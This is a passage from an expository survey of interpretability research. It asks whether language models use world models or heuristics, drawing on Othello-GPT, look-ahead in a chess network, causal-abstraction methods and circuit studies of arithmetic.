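The labels matter because the players alternate. On odd turns "mine" means black, and on even turns it means white. Reading colours from this record therefore requires counting "mine" as evidence for black on one turn and against it on the next. A linear probe can't do this because its weights are fixed, but a nonlinear probe can take the turn into account. A linear probe may therefore fail only because the researcher chose the wrong description of the world. This is a serious problem in domains less orderly than a board game.

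The discovery also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a fixed vector to the residual stream at every layer, using the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours". This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. It also largely addresses the concern that, with a powerful probe, the experimenter's tools rather than the model compute the board state, because adding a vector involves very little computation.

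### Why editing the board does not give a share

The edit removed about 96% of the errors. This figure measures how well an edited board controls the output when the experimenters impose it at every layer. It does not measure how much the network relies on the board when nobody interferes, so it is not the share of Othello-GPT's behaviour that comes from its internal model.

In the second half of a game, the network sometimes seems to find legal moves without first working out the board. For each move, Nanda and colleagues found the earliest layer at which the probes read the whole board correctly and the earliest at which the network's provisional predictions were all legal. If the network always worked out the moves from the board, the correct board should appear at an earlier layer than the legal moves. But from about the thirtieth move of a possible 60, the legal moves sometimes appeared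 first, and this happened more often as the game went on. The same pattern appeared when the researchers required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that make the moves legal.

Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so a simple rule about which squares are empty and what surrounds them could do well without the full board. The network also often has the right moves at this stage before it has the right board. Editing the network's internal board still worked on these late positions, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. This 94% reduction is almost the same as the earlier result.

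Nanda and colleagues suggest that Othello-GPT has several circuits for the same task. Alternatively, it may make a quick guess in early layers and refine it later using its internal representation of the board. In either case, the shortcut and the board representation overlap, and the edit's success does not measure how much each contributes.

### A bag of heuristics for a board game

Othello-GPT's task has two stages, computing the board from the moves and then the legal moves from the board. The student researchers who described the model as a bag of heuristics in 2024 studied both stages, but their most precise figures are for the second.

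A move is legal if a line of the opponent's discs runs from the chosen square to one of the player's own. Each row or column has room for 42 such patterns, counting both directions, and the diagonals add another 364, which makes 1,036 in all. The researchers looked for neurons that are active when certain patterns are on the board. They scored each neuron by combining its precision $P$ (how often one of its patterns is present when the neuron is active) with its recall $R$ (how often the neuron is active when one of its patterns is present):

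$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A perfect detector scores 1. Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99, each for a group of patterns that make the same move legal. In three of the eight layers alone, such neurons covered 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns.

The 75.2% is a share of the listed patterns, not of the network's correct predictions. A line with one trapped disc comes up far more often than a line with six, so neurons for a few common patterns could matter more than neurons for many rare ones. A high F1 score shows only that the neuron's activity matches the pattern, so it has the same limitation as an accurate probe.

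The researchers therefore ablated the neurons. In layers 3 to 6, counting from zero, this lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of only 1.5 percentage points and barely affected other moves. If ten moves are legal, a network trained on random play should give each about 10%, so the drop is noticeable but modest. Other neurons may also make up for the missing one. In the final layer, ablating pattern neurons raised the probability of the move by an average of 15 points. These neurons lower the probability of legal moves, possibly to keep the probabilities even. Adding up ablation effects would therefore count their contribution as negative, even though they probably help the network predict correctly.

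There is less evidence about the first stage. The researchers traced how the network works out which squares are empty, an easy task because a square outside the centre stays empty until someone plays there. They also traced one rule for the colours in detail. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the rule pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule is sometimes wrong because it doesn't depend on who owns B4 and C4, and the network then takes more layers to reach the right answer. The probes also showed the network's record of many squares wavering from layer to layer, as one would expect if many unreliable rules were being combined.

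From this, the researchers' best guess was that Othello-GPT uses a bag of heuristics, though they said they could not rule out that it also learned a short general algorithm. The claim that heuristics compute the board is therefore a reasonable conjecture based on a worked example and some suggestive patterns. There is much more evidence that individual neurons detect legal-move patterns.

### What else could a transformer do?

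One reply to this work was that a transformer may be unable to compute the board in a more algorithmic way. The obvious procedure is to update the board after every move, as a human player would. This takes up to 60 steps in sequence, and Othello-GPT has only eight layers. It also can't start from the finished board for the previous move, because that board is complete only in a late layer, and a transformer can't send it back to the early layers that would need it for the next move. A method that works on many parts of the board at once, using partly finished information, may be close to the best available.

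An algorithm is also hard to recognise when it runs in parallel. A programmer could check for legal moves in Othello with a short loop that applies one rule to every square and direction. If all the checks ran at once, the same program would look like 1,036 separate pattern detectors. The neurons in Othello-GPT could be one rule laid out in this way, or they could be separately learned rules that happen to be similar.

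If a common rule generates the detectors, they should be equally reliable everywhere on the board, for rare patterns as well as common ones. If the network learned each detector separately, its reliability should depend on how often its pattern occurred in training. Most of the 2024 evidence is about whether the detectors exist rather than whether they have a common source.

The argument about depth weakens the case that a model using many local rules has no real understanding of the game, but it does not show that Othello-GPT has learned a general solution. A network with separate neurons for each square has learned nothing about squares it has never seen, even if the rules all have the same form.

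### Whether a patchwork can be a world model

Mitchell and the researchers who think Othello-GPT has a world model agree on most of these facts. She and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove the result of Nanda and colleagues.

She argues that a world model should capture something causal about the world, be relevant to the system's tasks, be abstract rather than a large set of statistical associations, and be efficient to use. She thinks the editing experiments establish the first two properties for Othello-GPT but not the last two. She compares its board representation to Ptolemy's system of epicycles, which predicted the planets' motions by adding circles to circles, and contrasts this with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system that makes many questions easy to answer.

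On the opposing reading, how the network computes the board doesn't affect whether it has an internal model of it. The linear probes and the edits meet most of the definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, and the heuristics are only how the network maintains that model.

The opposing reading is better supported as a claim about what Othello-GPT represents. Mitchell's is more useful for predicting how the model would cope with a change of rules or board size, because that depends on how general its computation is. Measuring the share due to heuristics or to an internal model is difficult because the same prediction can count fully towards both. If heuristics compute the board and the board determines the move, each accounts for the whole prediction, at different stages.

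### Looking ahead in chess

Othello-GPT is a small model trained for research, whereas Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that other people built to win. Leela normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves, but Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network alone. It is a transformer with 109 million weights that receives the current position and chooses a move in one pass, and it plays far better than most amateurs. The researchers asked whether it considers future moves internally or relies entirely on heuristics about the current position.

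In one of their puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The network handles each square much as a language model handles a token, so the researchers could edit the activations for one square at a time. If the network looks ahead, the activations for h4 should affect its output for the knight move, even though the knight doesn't go there.

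The researchers replaced the activations for a square with those from a slightly altered position. Doing this in one of the middle layers to the destination of the third move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the first move's destination and the altered square, the most important other square had an average effect of only 0.55.

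One attention head in the chess network often moves information from the destination of the third move to the destination of the first. Removing a single number, the attention between those two squares, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe identified the destination of the third move 92% of the time, compared with 15% when used on a network with random weights. Together, these findings are good evidence that the network looks ahead in these puzzles.

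But Jenner and colleagues chose the puzzles to make look-ahead likely. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept those in which a much weaker network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at most 10%, while Leela gave each at least 50%. The weaker network also had to give the opponent's reply a fairly high probability, so that there would be one clear line of play to look for. This left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%.

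The researchers also selected the altered positions, looking for small changes that made Leela abandon the correct move while hardly affecting the weaker network. This was a sensible way to find a mechanism that the weaker network lacks, but the average effects therefore don't describe ordinary changes to ordinary positions.

The 2.5% figure doesn't measure how often Leela looks ahead, because a weak network's success on a puzzle shows that heuristics can solve it, not that Leela solves it that way. Leela might look ahead in many of the discarded positions, or in hardly any. The evidence for look-ahead also varied among the selected puzzles. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original set, the winning line began with a piece moving to a square where the opponent immediately captured it, and the evidence was noticeably weaker in the rest. Estimating how often Leela looks ahead would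 require a random sample of positions from real games and a test that works when the best line is unclear or Leela gets it wrong. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they can't describe the role of look-ahead across all positions.

### Swapping states between two inputs

The Othello and chess experiments each use an intervention designed for one game. Causal abstraction is a more general way to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares a network to the weather or an economy, which also have huge numbers of small interacting variables. It describes a good explanation as one that replaces these variables with a few larger ones that have the same effects.

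Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two, stores the result at some location, and then adds the third. The experimenter runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6, then repeats the first run with the state at that location copied from the second. The answer depends on what the location holds:

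| What the location holds | Calculation after the swap | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The first number | 4 + 2 + 3 | 9 |
| The sum of the first two | (4 + 5) + 3 | 12 |
| The sum of all three | 4 + 5 + 6 | 15 |

If the network answers 12, the hypothesis has passed one test. A location that holds the sum of the last two numbers would also give 12, because 1 + (5 + 6) is 12, so experimenters need many different pairs. The proportion of swaps in which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts is the interchange intervention accuracy:

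$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps with the predicted answer}}{\text{all swaps tested}}$$

Swapping states is a stricter test than probing. Geiger and colleagues compared the two on Google's language model BERT, which they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. For example, "Every baker eats no bread" contradicts "No angry baker eats no bread". A good algorithm would first work out how the matching phrases are related, then combine the results. Probes could read the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location they tested, but swapping states had the predicted effect at only a few. A researcher with only the probe results would have greatly overestimated how much of the network uses this relation.

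The algorithm did not fit all the sentences, so Geiger and colleagues measured how widely it applied. They took 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly and linked two examples if swaps in both directions gave the predicted answers. Then they looked for the largest group in which every example was linked to every other. The size of this group, as a percentage of the 1,000, is an early measure of the share of examples that the algorithm fits. It is a strict measure, because one failed swap with any member keeps an example out of the group.

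### Assigning different inputs to different algorithms

An IIA of 70% is hard to interpret because the algorithm might describe the network perfectly on most inputs and not at all on the rest, or it might be slightly wrong everywhere. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) handles the first possibility by letting different algorithms explain different inputs.

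Researchers fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2 to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible problems. Swapping internal states between inputs showed that the network held the three numbers separately in the early layers and only their total by the last layer. In the layers between, no single description fitted well, because a location might behave like the sum of the first two numbers for some inputs and like something else for others.

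The method then divides up the inputs as follows:

1. Test every candidate algorithm on swaps between all pairs of inputs.
2. Choose a minimum IIA, such as 90%.
3. For each algorithm, find the largest set of inputs on which it reaches this minimum.
4. Assign the largest of these sets to its algorithm, remove those inputs, and repeat with the rest.

Inputs that no candidate explains go to a trivial algorithm, which links the question to the answer without specifying any steps in between. Pîslar and colleagues call the proportion of inputs that the candidates do explain the strength of the combined hypothesis. If 300 of the 1,000 sums fitted one algorithm, 200 fitted another and 500 fitted neither, the strength would be 50%.

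In a second task, GPT-2 evaluated logical expressions with 64 possible inputs. When the researchers required every swap to succeed, no single algorithm covered more than half the inputs. One combination of two algorithms covered 75%, and another covered 88%. Each input has one assigned algorithm, so the percentages, including the unexplained remainder, add up to 100. Of the methods that use internal states, this one comes closest to measuring shares of a model's behaviour.

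However, the figures depend heavily on the minimum IIA. When the researchers required only 80% of the swaps to succeed, each algorithm on its own covered all the inputs in the logic task. The same network can therefore count as half explained or fully explained by one algorithm, depending on how many failed swaps the researcher accepts. The order of assignment also matters, because an input that fits two algorithms goes to whichever is assigned its set first, although the network might use both at once. Each test involves a pair of inputs, so whether an input fits an algorithm depends partly on the other inputs in its set.

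The method also doesn't yet compare shallow statistics with internal models. All the candidates in these experiments were stages of sensible procedures for arithmetic or logic. The unexplained inputs could involve shallow rules or, equally, a sensible procedure that nobody thought to test. Researchers could add a shallow rule to the candidates, such as matching the verb to the nearest noun, and count the inputs it explains. This would be useful on a task where the rival mechanisms are well understood, but for ordinary text researchers would first have to know what the candidates are.

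### When any algorithm fits

To swap the sum of two numbers, a researcher has to know where the network stores it. Networks seldom store it in a single neuron, so researchers train an alignment map, a reversible function that transforms the activations to put the hypothesised quantity in one place. They make the swap there and then reverse the function. Most work uses only linear maps, on the assumption that networks store information linearly.

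Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without that restriction, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the task, given fairly weak assumptions. The most important are that each layer preserves enough information to tell all inputs apart, and that each layer's activations can be set to produce any desired output. The map itself can then do the algorithm's computation, by recovering the input, calculating what the algorithm would do, and finding activations that make the network give that answer.

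Their experiments show that this is a practical problem. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm records the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose between them. With a flexible enough map, Pythia models with random weights reached an IIA of 100% on new test sentences, even though they could not do the task. By this measure, one could attribute all of an untrained network's behaviour to the hypothesised algorithm.

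Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a trained model that had learned the task. This is reassuring for results such as the linear edits to Othello-GPT. But allowing only linear maps can also hide a mechanism that stores its information in another form, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks do this with some concepts. Allowing slightly more complicated maps will generally raise the IIA, and there is no agreed limit on how complicated they can be, so a share measured this way would depend on the limit the researcher chooses.

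Restricting the map doesn't guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check almost exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute this, such as checking that at least one input is true and that not both are, or checking separately for each of the two cases in which only one is true.

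The researchers found 85 parts of the network that could each do the whole task alone. On average, each part's activations were consistent with about 536 interpretations as logical steps. The researchers also tested two algorithms by swapping states, and found 159 ways of matching them to the network with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. Both algorithms had perfect matches, so the researchers could not tell from this test which one the network used.

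When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when they trained a network on several tasks at once, at least up to four tasks, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models are vastly larger than these networks but also learn far more, so it is unclear which effect would dominate. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might be less severe in real language models, but argue that someone would have to show why.

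Having several explanations for the same network can be harmless if the aim is to predict or control it, since they may all give the same predictions for the interventions that matter. It is also harmless for measuring the share of behaviour that comes from internal models if the explanations differ only in where the network carries out the same algorithm. But if one explanation consists of shallow rules and another of an internal model, and both pass every test, a researcher needs a further reason to prefer one, such as simplicity or success on inputs outside the original test.

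## Circuit studies of arithmetic

Several teams have studied how language models add, some in nearly the same model, and their descriptions of the method range from a bag of heuristics to trigonometry. Addition should suit circuit studies, because every sum has one right answer, the inputs are easy to vary, and the models do the whole calculation in a single pass.

### Finding the parts that matter

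Nikankin and colleagues began by looking for the components of Llama3-8B that affect its answers to simple sums. They used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. For 226 - 68, it works like this:

1. Run the model on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and save its activations.
2. Run the model on "226 - 68 =", but replace the activation of one attention head or MLP layer with the saved one.
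3. Measure how much the probability of 158 falls and how much the probability of 38, the answer to the other problem, rises.
4. Repeat this for every component and average the results over many prompts.

Let $P$ and $P^*$ be the probabilities before and after the swap, $r$ the correct answer and $r'$ the answer to the other problem. The effect of a component is

$$E(r, r') = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right] - 1$$

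Suppose a swap lowers the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises the probability of 38 from 0.001 to 0.003. The ratio for 38 is 3, the ratio for 158 is 2, and the effect is 1.5. Because the formula uses ratios, the rise of 0.002 for 38 counts for more than the fall of 0.4 for 158. The effects are suitable for ranking components, but they don't measure what share of the answer each component contributes.

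Very few attention heads have a large effect. Three matter for all four operators, and each copies information from one token (the first number, the operator or the second number) to the equals sign. The middle and late MLP layers then have a strong effect at the equals sign, where a linear probe can read the answer only from layer 16 onwards. These layers evidently compute the answer.

The resulting circuit contains every MLP layer but only 6 of the model's 1,024 attention heads for addition, subtraction and division, and 20 for multiplication. To test it, the researchers replaced the activation of every component outside the circuit with its average over all arithmetic prompts. They then divided the logit of the correct answer by the highest logit of any answer, and called the result NL. The faithfulness of a circuit $c$ is

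$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\varnothing)}{NL(M) - NL(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component set to its average. The circuit scored 0.96.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance, but they base this figure on ratios of logits, not on accuracy. Suppose NL, the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit, is 0.5 with every component averaged and 1 in the full model. A faithfulness of 0.96 then requires an NL of 0.98. If the highest logit is 20, the correct answer's logit is 19.6, so some wrong answer is about 1.5 times as probable and the model gets the sum wrong. Adding the same number to every logit also changes this ratio, even though the probabilities stay the same.

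The circuit also includes all the MLP layers, which do the calculation. The score therefore shows that the model can do these sums with only a small fraction of its attention heads. It would be just as high if the MLP layers looked up every answer in a table.

The study is also limited because the researchers used only prompts that the model answered correctly. This makes little difference for addition and subtraction in Llama3-8B, which gets at least 96% of them right. But Pythia-6.9B, which they also studied, gets only 4% of subtractions right, so its subtraction circuit explains only rare successes. Any share of behaviour measured on such prompts leaves out the failures, where one would expect to see evidence of a patchy mechanism.

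### The neurons behind 158

The researchers next patched individual neurons. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the 16 middle and late layers were enough for high faithfulness on a given operator. Roughly 45% of each operator's important neurons were unique to it.

Several of these neurons should help compute 226 - 68 = 158. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is active for numbers greater than 100, which includes 226, and another for numbers that end in 8, which includes 68. Attention heads copy this kind of information to the equals sign. Some later neurons respond to a property of one input, such as whether the first number is even, and mostly supply information to the layers after them. Others respond to both inputs together and directly raise the logits of certain answers. A neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers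 in that range. A neuron in layer 29 raises the logits of answers divisible by 8, so it should contribute nothing here because 158 is not divisible by 8.

Simple recall can't explain how the model does these sums. There are over 90,000 pairs of inputs between 0 and 300 and only 3,200 important neurons per operator, and most of those neurons respond to a broad class of sums.

Nikankin and colleagues classed 91% of these neurons as heuristics. They looked at the neurons' activity and listed types of rule, such as number ranges, remainders and digit patterns. A program then compared each neuron with each rule. If a rule covers 1,000 prompts, the program takes the neuron's 1,000 highest-scoring prompts and counts a match if the rule covers at least 600 of them.

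An overlap of 60% means more for a narrow rule than for a broad one. A random list of prompts would overlap by about 10% with a rule that covers a tenth of all prompts, but by about 50% with the rule "the first number is even", which covers about half of them. Each neuron also has many chances to match a rule, since the remainder rules alone allow 83 possibilities for each input and for the answer. The 91% is therefore the proportion of important neurons that resemble at least one rule, in some cases loosely, and not the proportion of the calculation that the rules explain.

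The ablations are better evidence. When the researchers removed all the neurons of one heuristic type, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the prompts that heuristic covers, and by less on other prompts. Several heuristics support each answer, so the rest can often make up for a missing one. Removing neurons from several of the heuristics that apply to a prompt did far more damage than removing the same number from heuristics that don't. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. This counts against a complete backup mechanism, which patching components one at a time could have missed.

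In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers from the model, the incorrect ones had more relevant heuristic neurons on average, but those neurons added slightly less to the logit of the right answer. Some rules are unreliable. For example, a neuron that detects whether the first number is even might activate for most even numbers but not for 226.

### Adding angles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give what looks like a very different account. They studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, two of the models that Nikankin and colleagues used, as well as Llama3.1-8B, an update of Llama3-8B. They found that the models represent a number from 0 to 99 by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Moving along the line while going round a circle traces out a helix. For a number $a$, the helix has a linear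 term, $a$, and a pair of terms for each period $T$:

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right), \quad \sin\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right)$$

To add two numbers, the model would add their angles on each circle, much as one adds hours on a clock. This is the "Clock" procedure, which other researchers had found in small transformers trained on modular addition. For 36 + 59, it gives:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum, less full turns | What it shows |
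|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | The answer is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | The answer ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The answer is 95 |

In principle, the largest circle is enough for this sum. But neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so a small error would turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle with a period of 2, 94 and 96 are both on the opposite side from 95, so the small circles can correct the large one.

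To test the helix, the researchers ran GPT-J on one sum and patched in the activation for a different first number. The real activation raised the logit of the corresponding answer by 8.34. A nine-term helix fitted to that activation raised the logit by 7.21, or 86% as much, while a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. The 1.13 gap between the helix and the real activation is enough to change the relative probability of two answers by a factor of about three.

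The 86% measures how well the helix describes an input, not how much of the addition the Clock procedure explains. The evidence for the procedure is less complete. Formulas based on the helix, used in place of the real inputs to about 4,600 important neurons, gave roughly 75% of the performance. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model combines angles using identities such as

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$$

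but they could not isolate this step. The helix for the answer also had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and they think it likely that Llama uses a modified procedure. Like Nikankin and colleagues, they patched only prompts that the model answers correctly.

GPT-J's errors support a mechanism of this general kind. Over 70% of its wrong numerical answers are exactly 10 too high or 10 too low. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the errors don't fit the pattern of forgotten carries, which would make answers 10 too low, and only when the units add up to 10 or more. They trace the errors to the last stage, where the model turns the helix into logits and favours all numbers with the same last digit as the correct answer.

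### Rough sizes and exact digits

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds numbers using two parallel paths. The evidence comes from attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another in a more readable stand-in for the model. For 36 + 59, one path combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and gives an answer near 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to look up that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

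The exact path contains a memorised table of one-digit sums, which the model also uses in text that contains no written sum. For example, the feature for 6 + 9 is active in an academic citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is a single example, but it is good evidence that the lookup depends on the numbers rather than the wording around them.

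When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. The features they traced carry out a different method, so a model's account of its own arithmetic is not good evidence of how it got the answer.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modular Arithmetic* that models have a separate circuit for each digit of the answer. They looked for neurons whose activity depends on the digits in one position. For example, 157 + 431 and 767 + 211 have the same units problem, 7 + 1, so a neuron in the units circuit should respond similarly to both. They then swapped the activations of one circuit between two sums. The model normally answers 578 to 347 + 231 and 773 to 261 + 512. When the units circuit had its activations from the second sum, the model's answer to the first became 573.

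In Llama 3 8B, these swaps changed the intended digit of an addition, and no other digit, in 51% of cases for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the figures were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. Random changes would rarely produce exactly the predicted number, so the digit circuits are real, but the swaps often fail. On average, about 60% of the neurons in each MLP layer examined belonged to a digit circuit, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. Nikankin and colleagues selected neurons by their effect on the answer, while the digit-circuit study selected them by their sensitivity to digits, and a neuron can be sensitive to a digit without having much effect on the answer.

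Baeumel and colleagues suggest that some heuristic neurons are fragments of digit circuits. In a small qualitative study, they found a neuron for even answers in the units circuit, which fits because the units digit determines whether a number is even. They found a neuron for answers from 900 to 999 in the hundreds circuit. But not every heuristic neuron can be such a fragment, because the neuron for answers between 150 and 180 depends on the hundreds and tens digits together, and the one for multiples of 8 depends on all three digits.

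### One adder for sums and months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest evidence that neurons that look like heuristics can form a single procedure. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model adds in base 10, even though it represents months in a circle and a circle with 12 positions would be the natural way to answer. It treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers. When the researchers copied the intermediate result into an ordinary sum, the model answered with the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never with a month.

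They traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, or 0.2% of the layer. The model also uses these neurons for weekdays, hours and plain sums. The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the answer's position on a circle with that period. Two of the neurons respond to whether the answer is odd or even. Without these two, the model gives more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

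Setting all 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other MLP neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. These figures are among the clearest in the field, but they aren't shares of the model's accuracy, because the two drops, 71 and 9 points, add up to 80 rather than 95, and the rest of the network was intact in both tests. The researchers also had to amplify the circles well beyond their natural size to steer the model's answers. For this reason, Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary of the work, describes the account as compelling but incomplete.

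A model with a general adder can still fail at tasks that use it. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that the same model answers every month question correctly when the sum is 12 or less, but only 36.3% of all questions with sums up to 96. Feucht and colleagues found that even on month questions the model got wrong, it had computed the right sum in 63% of their swaps. Many of the errors therefore come from turning a number such as 30 back into a month. The adder works better than the model's answers would indicate, so studying it alone would overestimate how well the model can count months.

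### Symbols, words and code

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether three Llama models use the same neurons for arithmetic presented as "7 + 5 =", as a story about apples and as a line of Python. If the models had learned arithmetic as a set of text patterns, one might expect different neurons to handle each format. The researchers ranked the neurons for each format separately, using the same kind of patching as Nikankin and colleagues, and then took the neurons that ranked highly in all three formats.

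The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, so the formats share a small core of neurons. When the researchers kept only 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer in the late MLP layers, faithfulness for addition and subtraction came close to the full model's. Removing the shared neurons quickly lowered faithfulness, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

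Naganna and colleagues also looked at problems that Llama-3-8B solves in one format but not another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. They conclude that most failures come from the wrong activity in a shared circuit, not from the use of a different circuit.

That is plausible, but the transfer doesn't prove it. The activations from a successful run already contain information about the correct answer, so copying them may only pass that answer to a part of the network that can output it. The result shows that the shared neurons can produce the right output in every format, but not what went wrong in the failed run. In that run, the model could have misread the problem or used other neurons before the calculation began.

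On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons fell into exactly the same heuristic families in all three formats, ranging from 20.1% for multiplication to 53.9% for addition. Partial agreement was much higher. Some of the mismatch may come from neurons near the 60% threshold, which could gain or lose a label with a small change in activity.

### Which disagreements are about facts

Some of these accounts disagree about facts. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* attributes the approximate size of the answer mainly to MLP layers and the exact remainders, such as odd or even, mainly to attention layers. Kantamneni and Tegmark find that MLP neurons do both, as do Feucht and colleagues. The earlier paper mainly studied a fine-tuned GPT-2, so each finding may be right for the models studied.

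Baeumel and colleagues tested how Llama handles carrying. They took the units circuit from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12, and put it into 347 + 231, which normally gives 578. If Llama combined a rough size with a last digit, as Claude seems to, the answer should be 582, the number closest to 578 that ends in 2. If the digit circuits are independent and something else handles the carry, it should be 572. Over 200 such pairs, answers like 572 gained much more probability than answers like 582. Not every pair separates the two accounts this clearly, but experimenters could choose pairs that do. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) attributes carrying to a heuristic that looks only one digit ahead, which works fairly well for adding two numbers but fails when there are more. A rough rule may therefore link the digit circuits, even if each circuit is orderly.

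The dispute over whether to call these circuits "heuristics" or an "algorithm" is largely about description. Nikankin and colleagues would class a neuron that is active for even answers as a remainder heuristic, while Feucht and colleagues would call it part of the circle with a period of 2. Both descriptions predict the same activity and the same effect of removing the neuron. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) calls the 28-neuron circuit a general and reliable algorithm, although its parallel computations, like the rules in a bag of heuristics, determine the answer only in combination. Papers also differ in what they mean by "heuristic". *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) defines heuristics by the structure of the task, regardless of what the neurons do, and allows that heuristic and exact computation may coexist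 in one model.

The neurons respond to the sizes, remainders and digits of numbers, and the model uses many of the same neurons in equations, stories and code. Under either name, then, the mechanism is not shallow in the sense of depending only on which words tend to follow which. One could therefore credit almost all of the 0.96 either to heuristics or to a representation of numbers, and the measurement would be the same.

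Whether the mechanism is called a general procedure or a set of separate rules matters when the name implies a prediction about new sums. As with the pattern detectors in Othello-GPT, a general procedure should be about equally reliable for common and rare inputs, while the reliability of separately learned rules should differ between them. The unreliable neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found suggest separate rules, but the regular cycles that Feucht and colleagues found suggest a general procedure. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to measure the same neurons on every pair of inputs, including the sums the model gets wrong.

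## Removing rival mechanisms one at a time

The arithmetic studies mostly describe one mechanism in different ways. For some other behaviours, researchers have found two mechanisms in the same model, one simpler than the other, and removed each in turn to see which matters more. These experiments apply the S and D example to real networks and are the most direct attempts to measure each mechanism's share of a behaviour.

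### Two ways to learn from examples in a prompt

If a prompt reads "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a language model will usually continue with "late". Its weights haven't changed, so it must have picked up the task from the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning and have proposed two kinds of attention head to explain it.

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the score of the token that followed it. For example, if a text contains "waxwing", which the model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing", the head attends to "ax" when "w" appears again and raises its score. It does the same for repeated nonsense, so it needs no representation of what the text is about.

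A function-vector head carries information about the task. To find such heads, researchers average each head's output over many prompts for one task, such as giving antonyms. They then shuffle the example answers ("hot: short, tall: cold"), so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task, and put the average in place of the head's output. The head's score is the rise in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

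$$S_{FV}(a) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a := \bar a) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt and $\bar a$ is the average output of head $a$.

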